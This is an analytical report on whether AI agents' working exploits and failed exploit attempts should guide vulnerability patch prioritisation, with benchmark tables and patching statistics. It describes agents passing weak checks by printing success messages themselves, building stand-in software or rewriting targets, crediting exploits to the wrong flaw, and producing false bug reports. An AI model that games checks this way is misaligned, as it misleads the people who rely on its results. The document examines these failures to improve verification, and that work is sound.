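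With standard defences switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). When the researchers reran the successful cases with the defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per flaw attempted, or about $260 per success with the defences off. The cost of three dollars per exploit therefore applies to web applications and packages but not to the kernel or the browser.

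These May 2026 results are already out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, regards Mythos Preview as a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI has since reported 33.7% on ExploitGym for GPT-5.6 Sol, though with longer runs.

These systems can't be ranked by their success rates because the tests are too different. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that their methods of assessment often could not be compared. The table shows how the tests differ.

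| Test | Flaws | What decided success | Success rate | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simsek and colleagues | 560 in npm packages | A checker for each type of flaw | 71% | $0.02 on average |
| Ullah and colleagues | 841 in open-source software | A generated script, reviewed by another agent | 51% | $2.77 per CVE on average |
| *FORGE* | 603 of the same 841 | A separate model | 68% | $1.50 per CVE on average |
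| Sajadi and colleagues | 40 critical web flaws | The benchmark's automated tests | 30% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 898 memory flaws | A captured flag and a judging agent | 17% | $34.55 per flaw (GPT-5.5) |
| Quantro Security | 3,029, mostly open source | A success marker and two controls | 72% | $2.83 median per exploit |

### Who decides that an exploit worked

An agent's own report of success is not evidence that its exploit works, because language models can write convincing accounts of flaws that do not exist. *Ulysses* (2026), a paper on verifying web exploits, cites the curl project's finding that about 20% of submissions to its bug bounty were mistaken AI-generated reports. In May 2026 GitHub revised its bounty programme to discourage such reports and encouraged researchers to demonstrate real harm.

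Running the exploit helps only if the check for success is hard to fool. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) ran an exploit-building system 338 times on 20 flaws in Java software. To pass, an exploit had to finish without an error and print a success message, which it was supposed to do only after confirming the damage. The researchers traced which code had run in the 116 exploits that passed and found that only 65 had reached the flawed code. The other 51 (44%) could pass without touching the vulnerability because the exploit itself printed the success message.

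CVE-GENIE separates writing an exploit from checking it, but one of its test cases shows why a reviewing agent is still useful. The flaw made a Python library crash with a particular error. The first checking script accepted any output that contained the error's name, which an exploit could simply have printed. After the reviewing agent objected, the next version of the script confirmed that the error came from the library's own code. When Ullah and colleagues removed the reviewing agents in a trial on 15 CVEs, genuine successes fell from 15 to 8 and false ones rose by 47%, which would be consistent with the other seven all being false.

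Agents can also replace or alter the software they are supposed to attack. When the real software would not install, some agents in the CVE-GENIE tests built a simplified substitute. *SmartPoC* (2025), a paper on flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), warns that a model can produce a passing exploit by rewriting the target code. Good checks can keep this rare. Expert reviewers agreed with more than 98% of the exploits that SmartPoC's checks had confirmed.

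A working exploit can be credited to the wrong CVE. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but reached 90 of them through a flaw other than the one it was given, and Mythos Preview did the same with 69 of its 226. A patching team that relied on such an exploit would move the named CVE up its queue and install the fix, but the attack would still work.

Wang and colleagues used judging agents to catch these cases and tested the judges on 58 runs that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the researchers every time. The Claude judge made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that used the wrong flaw. Claude was the only judge of the Mythos Preview runs, so the figure of 157 is probably slightly too high, by about five if the same error rate held.

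The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to run the exploit again after installing the patch. Callahan reports that Quantro did this for every success. The exploit had to produce a marker that the researchers had chosen in advance, and neither the patched version nor a harmless input was allowed to produce it. If an exploit stops working after the patch is installed, the patch very likely stopped it, which is what a patching team needs to know. A second company, Loginsoft, checked 998 of the results, though it had also supplied vulnerability data for the study.

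FORGE's judge based its verdicts on the output of the attacking agent's tools, not on the agent's own account. Shaikh audited 91 of the verdicts at levels 1 to 3 and found 84 valid (92.3%), six borderline and one probably false. Given the sample size, the true share of valid verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 97%. The audit checked the recorded outputs and the judge's summary against rules for each type of weakness, which is a weaker test than rerunning the exploits. Sajadi and colleagues did rerun their system's exploits in a fresh environment, following the instructions the system had written, and 11 of the 12 worked again.

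### The same success rate in every band

Even when good checks make a proof trustworthy, it may add nothing to what a defender can learn from the existing scores. FORGE provides the best public evidence on this, because Shaikh compared its results with the EPSS and CVSS scores of all 603 flaws.

| EPSS score | Flaws exploited at level 1 or above |
|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 68.6% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 68.0% |
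| 0.01 to 0.1 | 67.7% |
| 0.1 or more | 62.5% |

The rate also varied little across the CVSS bands. Depth of exploitation had almost no correlation with either score (0.06 for EPSS and 0.02 for CVSS, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The slightly lower rate in the top EPSS band is weak evidence of a real difference, because only about 32 of the 603 flaws scored that high.

Shaikh concludes that agents measure how far an attack can go once the conditions for it are in place, and that this is independent of the scores. FORGE's results give this some support, since 389 of the 409 flaws it exploited had an EPSS score below 0.1. A low EPSS forecast therefore does not mean that a flaw is hard to exploit.

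But a measure can be independent of EPSS and still be useless for ranking. To improve a patch queue, proofs would have to identify flaws that attackers later use and that EPSS rates too low. Shaikh compared proofs with scores but not with later attacks, and none of the other experiments tracked its flaws over time, so this has yet to be tested.

The flat rate could also mean that FORGE's test is too easy to be useful for ranking vulnerabilities. Once FORGE had a working test application, it exploited the flaw 96.5% of the time, so nearly all the variation in the overall rate comes from whether an agent managed to build the application. That depends on things like the programming language and the package's dependencies, and there is no reason to expect EPSS or CVSS to predict whether the build will succeed.

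A comparison with CVE-GENIE supports the same conclusion. Both systems attempted these 603 flaws. Both succeeded on 227 and both failed on 105, so they agreed on 332, or 55%. Two unrelated tests with the same success rates would agree about 51% of the time. Success seems to depend mostly on what each system was able to build, because the two should have agreed far more often if it depended mainly on the flaw.

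The design of the test applications also limits what a success means. The agent that writes them sets them up to be attacked. They pass error messages back to the attacker, contain sample data worth stealing, let an attacker write to some folders, and have no logins, rate limits or firewalls. Shaikh says that a level 2 result shows that the type of flaw permits data theft under favourable conditions, not that the same attack would work on a hardened system. All 603 flaws already had CVE numbers, so for most of them a success confirms that the CVE entry describes a real flaw, which the team had probably assumed anyway.

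The dataset is another problem, as Shaikh acknowledges. Every flaw came from CVE-GENIE's collection of recent open-source CVEs, which may be unusually similar in how exploitable they are. A sample that included old commercial software, network equipment and phones might show a relationship that doesn't appear in this one.

A working exploit can be more informative when it contradicts the bug's description. In one ExploitGym case, an automated tool reported a V8 bug that crashed only a developer build. The same input produced a harmless error on the normal build, so someone reading the report might well have treated the bug as minor. With the standard defences turned off, GPT-5.4 used the bug to run code on the normal build. The attack failed when the researchers turned the defences back on, but the bug was still more serious than its report suggested.

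### Cheap exploits and the attack records

Quantro draws a bolder conclusion than Shaikh, that organisations should treat exploitability by AI as a ranking signal in its own right. It argues that for decades, writing a reliable exploit took a skilled person days or weeks, so attackers could use only a fraction of the known flaws. EPSS was trained on attacks from that period, and the KEV catalog records the same attackers' choices. Quantro's chief executive, Sasan Padidar, says both answer the question "Will a human attacker take the time to exploit this?" If an exploit now costs three dollars, a flaw that attackers used to ignore may no longer be safe to ignore.

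Two of its statistics are meant to show how much the current rankings miss, but neither is as striking as it looks. Of the 2,183 flaws that its agents exploited, 73% had EPSS scores below 0.25, and 1,933 (89%) were absent from the KEV catalog. Most CVEs have very low EPSS scores, however, and in FORGE's sample 95% were below 0.1. By that standard, EPSS already flags an unusually large share of the exploited flaws, since 27% score 0.25 or more.

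The 89% is also close to what other researchers have found without using agents. Miggo Security matched 572 known exploits to flaws in open-source software, and 88% of those flaws were not in the catalog, according to BetaNews' *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits*. This is unsurprising because most flaws with working exploits have never been reported as used in an attack.

About 11% of the proved flaws, 250 in all, were in the KEV catalog. Quantro's announcement does not give the share for the 846 flaws its agents failed to exploit, which is needed to test its claim. If that share was much lower, a proof would provide some information about attacks, but if it was also about 11%, the proofs would add nothing. Even a large difference would need careful interpretation, because famous flaws have more public documentation, which makes them easier for an agent to exploit.

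Attack records are another way to test whether cheap exploits have already widened attackers' choice of targets. If they had, the number of flaws exploited soon after disclosure should have risen sharply, but it hardly changed in VulnCheck's data. The cost of writing exploits had already fallen, since Ullah and colleagues built theirs with models that were on sale in 2025. The rise in n-day attacks in Google's narrower count partly supports Quantro, but it amounts to only a few more flaws a month.

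A change in attackers' behaviour that has only just begun may not yet appear in records of past attacks. Access rules and safety filters have kept the strongest models away from many would-be attackers. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal filters on, it made no progress towards an exploit. However, some open-source models already find bugs about as well as Mythos does, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). If attackers begin to use agents against flaws they once ignored, EPSS will reflect this only after detectors have recorded the attacks, too late to warn the first victims.

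Even if Quantro is right about the future, its argument is a poor reason to rank flaws by whether a working exploit exists. If agents make nearly every flaw easy to exploit, having an exploit no longer distinguishes one flaw from another, and a team would still need some other way to predict which ones attackers will choose.

### Fourteen attacks among 720 proofs

Some arithmetic shows how little a test can do when most flaws pass it. Take 1,000 flaws and suppose that attackers use 14 of them, in line with VulnCheck's 1.4%. Suppose that agents build working exploits for 720, in line with Quantro's 72%. The share of proved flaws that attackers use is then:

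(share of attacked flaws that agents prove × share of all flaws attacked) ÷ share of all flaws proved

In the best case for proofs, agents prove all 14 attacked flaws. The share of proved flaws that attackers use is then 1 × 1.4% ÷ 72%, or 1.9%. A team that fixed 100 of the proved flaws at random would catch about two that attackers use, compared with between one and two if it chose from all 1,000. If agents prove attacked flaws at the same rate as the others, they prove about ten of the 14, and there is no gain.

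The two rates come from different samples, so the example does not describe any real collection of flaws. VulnCheck's rate includes attacks on older flaws. Quantro chose software that its system could run, and its sample was clearly richer in attacked flaws, since 11% of the proved ones were in KEV. VulnCheck's count is also narrow. EPSS researchers found that attackers had tried to exploit 6.4% of CVEs. At that rate, 64 of the 1,000 flaws would be targets, and up to 8.9% of the proved flaws would come under attack.

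If 72% of flaws pass a test, choosing among those that pass can be at most 1 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.4, times as good as choosing at random, however common attacks are. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's test on new flaws, EPSS caught 16 of the 40 flaws that attackers later targeted, eight times as many as the two that a random selection of the same size would have caught.

### Harder tests and an organisation's own systems

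By the same calculation, a working exploit could be more useful for deciding what to patch first if fewer flaws passed that test, because a more selective test can improve more on random choice.

| Test | Share of flaws that pass | Greatest possible gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Quantro Security, any verified exploit | 72% | 1.4 times |
| *FORGE*, level 1 or above | 68% | 1.5 times |
| *FORGE*, level 2 or above | 54% | 1.8 times |
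| Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview, defences off | 17% | 5.7 times |
| *FORGE*, level 3 | 5.5% | 18 times |
| Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview, defences on | 5% | 20 times |

These are upper limits. A test reaches its limit only if every flaw that attackers use passes it, and nobody has shown this for any of the tests. FORGE's level 3 might fall well short, because Shaikh capped some types of weakness at level 2. One of these is path traversal, which lets an attacker read files outside the permitted folder. Such a flaw can never reach level 3, however much attackers use it. A team that fixed the 33 flaws at level 3 first could also be putting off more important ones among the other 570.

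Grades separate flaws that a pass-or-fail test would group together. In a test by Anthropic on recently patched kernel flaws, Mythos crashed the machine with 18 of the 21 but produced only eight distinct working exploits, Axios reports. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench, which scores attacks on V8 in five tiers, the highest being the ability to run any code on the target, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Quantro rates flaws from 1 (easy) to 5 (hard) and estimates the time and cost an agent would need to exploit them. Cost may be the least useful of these grades, because when the median exploit costs less than three dollars, differences in cost will seldom decide whether a criminal goes ahead.

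Any grade that depends on what agents find difficult will also go out of date as agents improve. When the best agent exploits 17% of ExploitGym, successes are rare enough to be informative, and the greatest possible gain is 5.7 times. At the 33.7% that OpenAI reported a few months later, it falls to about three times. An organisation would have to retest its old flaws with each new generation of models, and its ranking would change even if the software and the attackers had not.

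Results from tests with the defences on stay useful for longer, because they depend partly on how the target is set up. These tests also suggest the most promising use of exploit proofs, which is to test copies of an organisation's own systems. An agent that attacks a faithful copy could find out whether an attacker can reach the flaw from the internet, whether the attacker must log in first, and whether the application ever uses the vulnerable part of a library. EPSS leaves out these local facts, and many organisations never collect them for CVSS. A successful attack on the copy would also be hard to dismiss.

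None of the experiments did quite this, but AXE came closest because its agents had a running application, its source code and the suspected location of a flaw, much as a company's own security team would. In a separate trial, AXE started from an ordinary code scanner's imprecise warnings, confirmed a known flaw, and built a working exploit for another that the developers had fixed without an advisory. Quantro's free scanner does a weaker check, comparing the services and versions that an organisation exposes to the internet with Quantro's collection of exploits. A match shows that an exploit worked on the same version somewhere else.

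Local tests would cost more than the figures in these papers suggest, because those figures cover only computing and the researchers chose software that was practical to run in a test environment. A hospital or bank would have to copy its own configurations, accounts and network rules, keep the copies up to date, and make sure that no exploit reached a live system. That is feasible for a handful of important applications but much harder for thousands of servers, so an organisation would probably first use EPSS, KEV and its own knowledge of which systems matter to decide which flaws to test.

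## What it means when an agent fails to produce an exploit

Patching proved flaws first delays fixes for the unproved ones, some of which are also exploitable. In the earlier example, agents built exploits for 720 of 1,000 flaws, and attackers used 14 of the 1,000. If agents prove attacked flaws at the same rate as the rest, about four of the 14 are among the 280 unproved ones. A team that fixes 100 flaws a month, proved ones first, would not reach any of those four for seven months.

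A working exploit that passes a careful check shows that the flaw is exploitable in the copy tested, but a failure is much weaker evidence. It may mean that nobody can exploit the flaw, or that the agent couldn't install the software. To find out how often agents miss exploitable flaws (false negatives), researchers need flaws that somebody has already exploited. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) used 100 of these from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for working attacks on the Linux kernel. With one run per flaw, the better of two settings reproduced 56 flaws and the other 47. Anyone who took the better setting's failures as a sign of safety would have postponed patching 44 flaws that people had already exploited.

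### Where the runs break down

CVE-GENIE, which rebuilds the original software and then attacks it, failed on 413 of the 841 flaws it attempted. *FORGE* classifies 110 of these as setup failures, 198 as runs that hit the limit on time or cost, and 52 as other errors in the virtual machine or the language model. The remaining 53 fall outside these groups.

Each attempt had a budget of five dollars and 45 minutes. Ullah and colleagues report that money ran out in about 80% of the 198 overruns, and that the agent was still trying to build the software in about 41% of the attempts that ran out of money. Adding these roughly 65 flaws to the 110 means that at least 42% of all failures came before any real attempt at an attack. The agent clearly spent its money on the exploit in only about 94 cases, fewer than a quarter of all failures. Some obstacles were trivial. For example, every flaw in the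 sample from Discourse, a forum program, was counted as a failure because the agents never managed to install it. Its instructions are links to outside documentation that they could not open.

Some of the other failures were correct exploits that a reviewing agent had rejected for lack of proof. The researchers checked 50 failures by hand and found 12 such cases. The sample is small, but at that rate about 100 of the 413 failures would be wrong. The strict checking that makes proofs more trustworthy also makes failures less trustworthy.

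Agents also fail more often when they have less information. Ullah and colleagues withheld information about 15 flaws that CVE-GENIE could reproduce reliably. It reproduced ten without the developers' fix and nine with only the CVE description. In the full test, it reproduced 15 of the 20 information leaks for which the advisory included exploit details, but only 5 of the 23 for which it didn't. When a vendor withholds all details, NIST assumes the worst and scores the flaw 10.0, whereas a ranking based on working exploits would tend to put the same flaw at the back of the patch queue.

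Most of FORGE's failures also come from building. In 179 of its 194 failures, it never got its small test application working. Building failed for 74% of flaws in Rust software, 45% in TypeScript and 6% in PHP. A Rust flaw was therefore about twelve times as likely as a PHP flaw to go untested, for reasons unrelated to how easily an attacker could exploit it.

Flaws in firmware, the software built into devices, are harder still to reproduce. *ReproBench* (2026) tested whether agents could do so from scratch. The agents averaged 13.9 out of 15 for collecting facts about each flaw, but only 3.7 out of 20 for getting the device's service to run outside the device. In 204 of 450 runs (45%), they gave up on the real target and demonstrated the same kind of flaw in a program of their own. Success or failure on such a stand-in reveals little about the device.

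An agent may produce no exploit because it was never tried on that type of flaw or lacks the tools to attack it. FORGE excluded 37 memory flaws before it began, and CVE-GENIE works only from a command line, so it struggles with attacks that need a graphical interface. The two agents in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) had no browser, so they failed on cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's code in another user's browser. They also consistently missed errors in an application's business rules and flaws that depend on precise timing. A team that ranked vulnerabilities by working exploits without knowing about these gaps would systematically postpone patching whole classes of them.

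Agents also fail because of simple mistakes. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), a paper on why automated penetration testing fails, describes an agent that attacked CVE-2018-7600 and sent the result to a command-line tool that was not installed on its machine. Criminals exploited this flaw in the website software Drupal on a large scale in 2018. The paper also lists agents that got partway into a system but could not finish the task, and agents that mistook an odd response for success.

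Finally, a model may refuse the task. Wang and colleagues counted 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, on the 898 memory flaws in ExploitGym. Those rates are a few per cent, but the researchers had special access with the providers' filters switched off. In 88% of cases, OpenAI's normal filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it ran any tools. A company that tested its vulnerability queue through an ordinary subscription could get many "failures" that reflected only the provider's policy.

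### Two systems on the same 603 flaws

Because FORGE drew its sample from CVE-GENIE's, the two sets of results show how often one system's failure is another's success.

| | FORGE succeeded | FORGE failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE succeeded | 227 | 89 | 316 |
| CVE-GENIE failed | 182 | 105 | 287 |
| Total | 409 | 194 | 603 |

FORGE triggered 63.4% of the flaws on which CVE-GENIE had failed and 71.8% of those on which CVE-GENIE had succeeded. FORGE's success rate on the whole sample was 67.8%, so learning that CVE-GENIE had failed on a flaw would have lowered FORGE's expected chance of success by only about four percentage points. That difference is real but very small for a result that might move a flaw from the front of the patching queue to the back.

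The 182 cases can't all be counted as CVE-GENIE errors, because the two systems had to meet different standards. CVE-GENIE had to exploit the original project, whereas FORGE attacked its own test application and counted a success as soon as an attack triggered the vulnerable function. About a fifth of FORGE's 409 successes went no further than that. If the same is true of the 182, roughly 146 involved serious effects such as stolen data. Even those attacks might fail against the original project, which may have had safeguards that FORGE's application lacked.

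FORGE's 89 failures are easier to interpret, since CVE-GENIE had exploited those flaws in the original software. In 79 cases, FORGE could not build its application.

Most of the 105 double failures are poor candidates for "not exploitable", because FORGE never built a running application to attack. Of FORGE's 179 building failures, 79 were on flaws that CVE-GENIE had exploited, and the other 100 were on flaws where CVE-GENIE had also failed. That leaves only about five flaws in the whole sample where FORGE attacked a running application without effect and CVE-GENIE failed as well. *FORGE* also warns that its lowest grade does not mean a flaw is unexploitable in production, because the application may never have run the vulnerable code.

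### Web flaws in late 2025

In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (October 2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues screened 20 agents on three CVEs, checking 16 features such as whether the agent could run scripts and recover from errors. Most lacked something essential. The researchers then ran the best three agents, each with three different language models, on 80 real web flaws. All 80 were exploitable, because the researchers had built a working exploit for each one. The strongest combination, an agent called OpenHands running Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 18 of them (22.5%) within three tries. A patch queue based on that agent's exploits might have postponed the other 62.

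| Type of flaw | Agent got the software running | Agent reproduced the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype pollution (tampering with JavaScript's built-in objects) | 75% | 63% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 80% | 60% |
| Path traversal | 45% | 36% |
| Cross-site scripting | 21% | 16% |
| Server-side request forgery | 15% | 15% |
| Remote code execution | 8% | 8% |
| SQL injection | 8% | 0% |

The second column closely follows the first. Agents did well on small libraries and badly on applications that need a database and several services. As a result, they failed most often on remote code execution and SQL injection, which can give an attacker control of the server or access to its database. Patching in order of these results would have left some of the most dangerous flaws until last.

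An agent can fail to exploit a flaw just because it has no login details. In a side experiment on 12 SQL injection flaws, the same agent triggered 8% without login details and 67% with a valid login token. A real attacker may well have an account or be able to register one.

The models in this test are more than a year old, and the researchers barred the agents from using a browser and limited each full attempt to an hour and five dollars. Newer models still miss many web flaws when they have little information. BB Arena (2026), a benchmark whose makers also sell training labs, gives agents 100 purpose-built web and API targets without source code or hints. In its November update, the best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. A target counts as solved only if the agent completes all four steps of an attack, so some of the other 78 may be partial successes. The leaderboard also omits the strongest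 security models.

### Flaws that the next model can exploit

An agent's verdict also ages, and successive models on ExploitGym show how fast.

| Model | Flaws exploited, of 898 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 303 | 33.7% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | about 436 | 48.5% |

Wang and colleagues published the first four results in May 2026. OpenAI reported the other two, the last in November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had longer runs, and the conditions for GPT-6 Cyber may also have differed. But if OpenAI counted successes as Wang and colleagues did, at least 421 of the 883 flaws that Opus 4.6 failed to exploit were exploitable, as were at least 279 (38%) of the 741 that Mythos Preview failed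 to exploit.

Anthropic saw an even sharper change on flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. In March 2026 the company wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The next month, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and came close another 29 times. These numbers count attempts. There were 250, starting from 50 groups of crashes, and nearly all the successful ones relied on the same two bugs, so many of the other bugs may still be hard to exploit. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, which confines an attacker who has taken over a web page. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on both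 Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.

An agent's failure to exploit a flaw can become outdated within months as newer models are released. GLM-5.1 exploited four of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested its successor, GLM 5.3, which anyone can download. For about $1,000 of computing, it worked backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and compromised six recent Firefox releases. A defender who had put off a patch because an agent failed in the spring would have been assuming that attackers would not switch to newer models.

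Claude Opus 4.7 exploited seven ExploitGym flaws, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped early because it had judged the flaw non-exploitable. It spent an average of 14 minutes per flaw, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, the strongest model, failed on 29 of the 120 flaws that GPT-5.5 exploited. It also reached the two-hour limit on 24% of all the flaws, and it was still exploiting additional flaws when the researchers gave it six hours. Across all runs, the models together exploited 239 flaws, 82 more than Mythos Preview did in its two-hour runs.

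### When people and tools judge a flaw unexploitable

Human experts can also fail to find an exploit that exists. Google patched CVE-2024-0519, a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine, in January 2024, after attackers had already used it. Researchers then tried and failed to reproduce it for more than a year, until Mythos Preview succeeded, according to gentic.news, which cites Seunghyun Lee, a co-author of ExploitBench. The model might have learned something useful about the flaw in training, but the researchers' failure was still no evidence of safety, because attackers already had a working exploit.

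Since 2008, Microsoft has published an Exploitability Index that labels each flaw in its updates by how likely attackers are to exploit it, from "Exploitation More Likely" to "Exploitation Unlikely", with a separate label for flaws already under attack. These forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Exploits appeared within 30 days for only 11 of the 41 flaws that Microsoft gave its highest rating in the first half of 2009. In March 2025 it rated CVE-2025-24054, a Windows flaw that can leak a user's password hash, "Exploitation Less Likely", but the security company Check Point recorded attacks starting eight days after the patch. One miss does not establish an error rate, and a "less likely" rating allows for some exploitation, but it is dangerous for a team to treat the label as permission to skip the patch.

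A vendor can declare its product "not affected" by a flaw in a component it uses. The standard format for this, Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), lets the vendor give a reason, for example that the product leaves out the vulnerable code or never runs it. This can be better evidence than an agent's failure to produce an exploit, because the vendor knows what is in its product and gives a reason that others can challenge. But the reason may be wrong or out of date, and customers can seldom check it. Even experts find it hard to decide which products a flaw affects. In 2023 Google first described CVE-2023-4863 as a flaw in Chrome, although it was in libwebp, an image library that many other programs include. Anybody who trusted that description would have thought the other programs were safe.

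Reachability analysis tries to determine automatically whether an application ever calls the vulnerable part of a library. Tools that work from source code can miss connections that a program makes only while it is running. Sui, Dietrich and colleagues tested 31 Java programs in 2020 and found that standard methods typically captured about 88% of the behaviour recorded when the programs ran. If the vulnerable function is in the missing 12%, the tool wrongly reports that an attacker can't reach it. An agent can catch that error by exploiting the flaw, but a failed attempt adds little support to the tool's conclusion unless the agent had a fair chance of succeeding.

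### How much a failure is worth

Even so, a failure is some evidence. How much depends on how often the agent succeeds on flaws that are exploitable. If *p* is the chance that a flaw is exploitable before the test, and *s* is the agent's success rate on exploitable flaws of that kind, then after a failure:

chance that the flaw is exploitable = *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Agent's success rate on exploitable flaws | Chance after a failure, if it was 50% before | Chance after a failure, if it was 90% before |
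|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
| 56%, as in *Patch-to-PoC* | 31% | 80% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |

When an agent fails to exploit a flaw, the estimated probability that the flaw is exploitable barely changes if the agent is weak, but falls a lot if the agent is strong, unless most flaws of that type are exploitable. Most open-source web flaws probably are, since FORGE triggered 96.5% of the flaws for which it had a working application. The probability that such a flaw is exploitable could therefore still be close to 50% after a very good agent fails.

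The success rate in the formula must match the conditions of the attempt. If the agent never got the software running, its chance of success was zero, so the failure should not change the estimate. A team should therefore record a run as "not tested" if the environment was never built, the agent refused or the budget ran out, and rank the flaw by its other scores. It should also record the model and date so that it knows which results to recheck when a stronger model appears.

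A failure means more when the agent has already shown that it can reach the flaw. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws and built working exploits that raise an attacker's privileges for 948 of them, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The model also reached the other 776 flaws, though its failure to exploit them doesn't prove they are safe. A failure is better evidence still when the agent succeeds in easy conditions and then fails after one thing changes. On ExploitGym, switching on the standard defences cut Mythos Preview's successes from 157 to 45. The 112 new failures are good evidence that the defences make an attack harder, because the agent had exploited each of those flaws without them.

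What the exploit was meant to do also matters. Carlini and colleagues describe a memory flaw in software that runs virtual machines, for which Mythos Preview could not produce a working exploit. They judged that an attacker who controlled one virtual machine could still easily use the flaw to crash the host. A hospital or cloud provider might need to fix it quickly even if nobody ever uses it to run code.

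There is also an economic reason to patch a flaw later if a strong agent has failed to exploit it after several hours. Many criminals will use agents much like the defenders', and they will probably start with the flaws those agents exploit quickly, because the others cost more to attack. This argument is weakest against patient attackers with skilled staff, and against anyone who buys access to a better model next year.

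Every way of ranking flaws postpones some that turn out to matter, so that alone is not a fair reason to reject using agents' failures. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, EPSS left out 24 of the 40 flaws that CISA later listed as exploited, and CVSS left out 35. Nobody has published how many of the flaws that agents failed to exploit were later attacked, so it is unknown whether agents' failures would do better or worse. Until somebody does, the safest use of a failure is to break ties between flaws that rank equally on EPSS, the KEV catalog and the importance of the system. If the agent was wrong, the flaw drops only a few places in the queue, and the team still fixes it.

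## How much organisations can patch, and what more proofs do to the queue

Most teams never reach the end of their patching queue, so a flaw that drops a few places may never be fixed. Many take weeks to fix even the flaws in CISA's KEV catalog, which attackers have already exploited.

According to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of break-ins by the telecoms company Verizon, 31% of breaches now start with a software vulnerability, more than start with stolen passwords. Verizon also collected scan results from more than 13,000 organisations to see how they dealt with the KEV flaws on their systems.

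| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KEV flaws in the median organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Share fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Share not fixed at all | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

A flaw counts as "fully fixed" only when every machine is patched, so one forgotten laptop among 300 machines leaves it partly fixed. In 2025, 58% of the flaws were partly fixed. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a much shorter, steady median of nine days from detection to closure, based on data from the security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion records. The nine days probably describe a typical machine, while the 43 days describe the last one to be patched.

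Organisations did more patching in 2025, but the number of findings grew faster. Qualys's records contain 295.8 million findings of KEV flaws for 2024 and 527.3 million for 2025. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 27% of findings were still open in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The organisations therefore closed about 343 million findings within four weeks in 2025, 59% more than the 216 million or so they closed in 2024.

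Verizon suspects there is a natural limit to how fast organisations can patch, which it calls a possible "speed of light". In each of the four years it studied, 60% to 70% of KEV findings were still open after a week, even in well-run organisations. CISA now wants organisations to fix the most urgent flaws within three days. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that Alex Pinto, the Verizon report's lead author, said in May that telling people to patch faster had become pointless because the volume makes it impossible.

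But the limit is on the share of findings that organisations close, and the number can still grow. They closed about nine times as many KEV findings within four weeks in 2025 as in 2022, though that growth did not keep up with the number of findings. Some of it probably took little extra work, since a tool that installs an update on 500 machines can usually install it on 5,000.

### Fifteen per cent a month

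KEV flaws are a small part of the backlog, and they get priority. For the rest, the best public estimates come from a series of studies by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, which used data from customers of the vulnerability management company Kenna Security. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3* covered nearly 300 organisations and found that a typical organisation, large or small, could fix about one in ten of its flaws. The best performers fixed more than twice as many as the average firm. Healthcare institutions took five times as long to fix flaws as the fastest industries. The earlier *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* found that half of all flaws took at least 90 days to fix and that 18% were still open after a year.

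Empirical Security's *The 500 Organization Reality Check* (2026) revisits the eighth volume, from 2021, which covered more than 500 organisations. The median organisation closed 15% of its open flaws each month. Empirical argues that this rate stayed roughly stable for years while the number of new CVEs rose from about 18,000 a year to 48,185 in 2025, so the gap must have widened. Despite its 2026 date, the analysis contains no newer measurements of patching speed. Its conclusion is plausible, but organisations have also increased the amount they fix, according to the Qualys data.

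### A queue of 1,000 flaws

Suppose a team has 1,000 open flaws and fixes 150 a month, which is Empirical's median rate. If 150 new flaws arrive each month, the backlog stays at 1,000. Now suppose that some test marks a share of the flaws as urgent, both in the backlog and among the new arrivals, and that the team fixes urgent flaws first. The time it needs to clear the urgent flaws is:

urgent flaws in the backlog ÷ (fixes per month − new urgent flaws per month)

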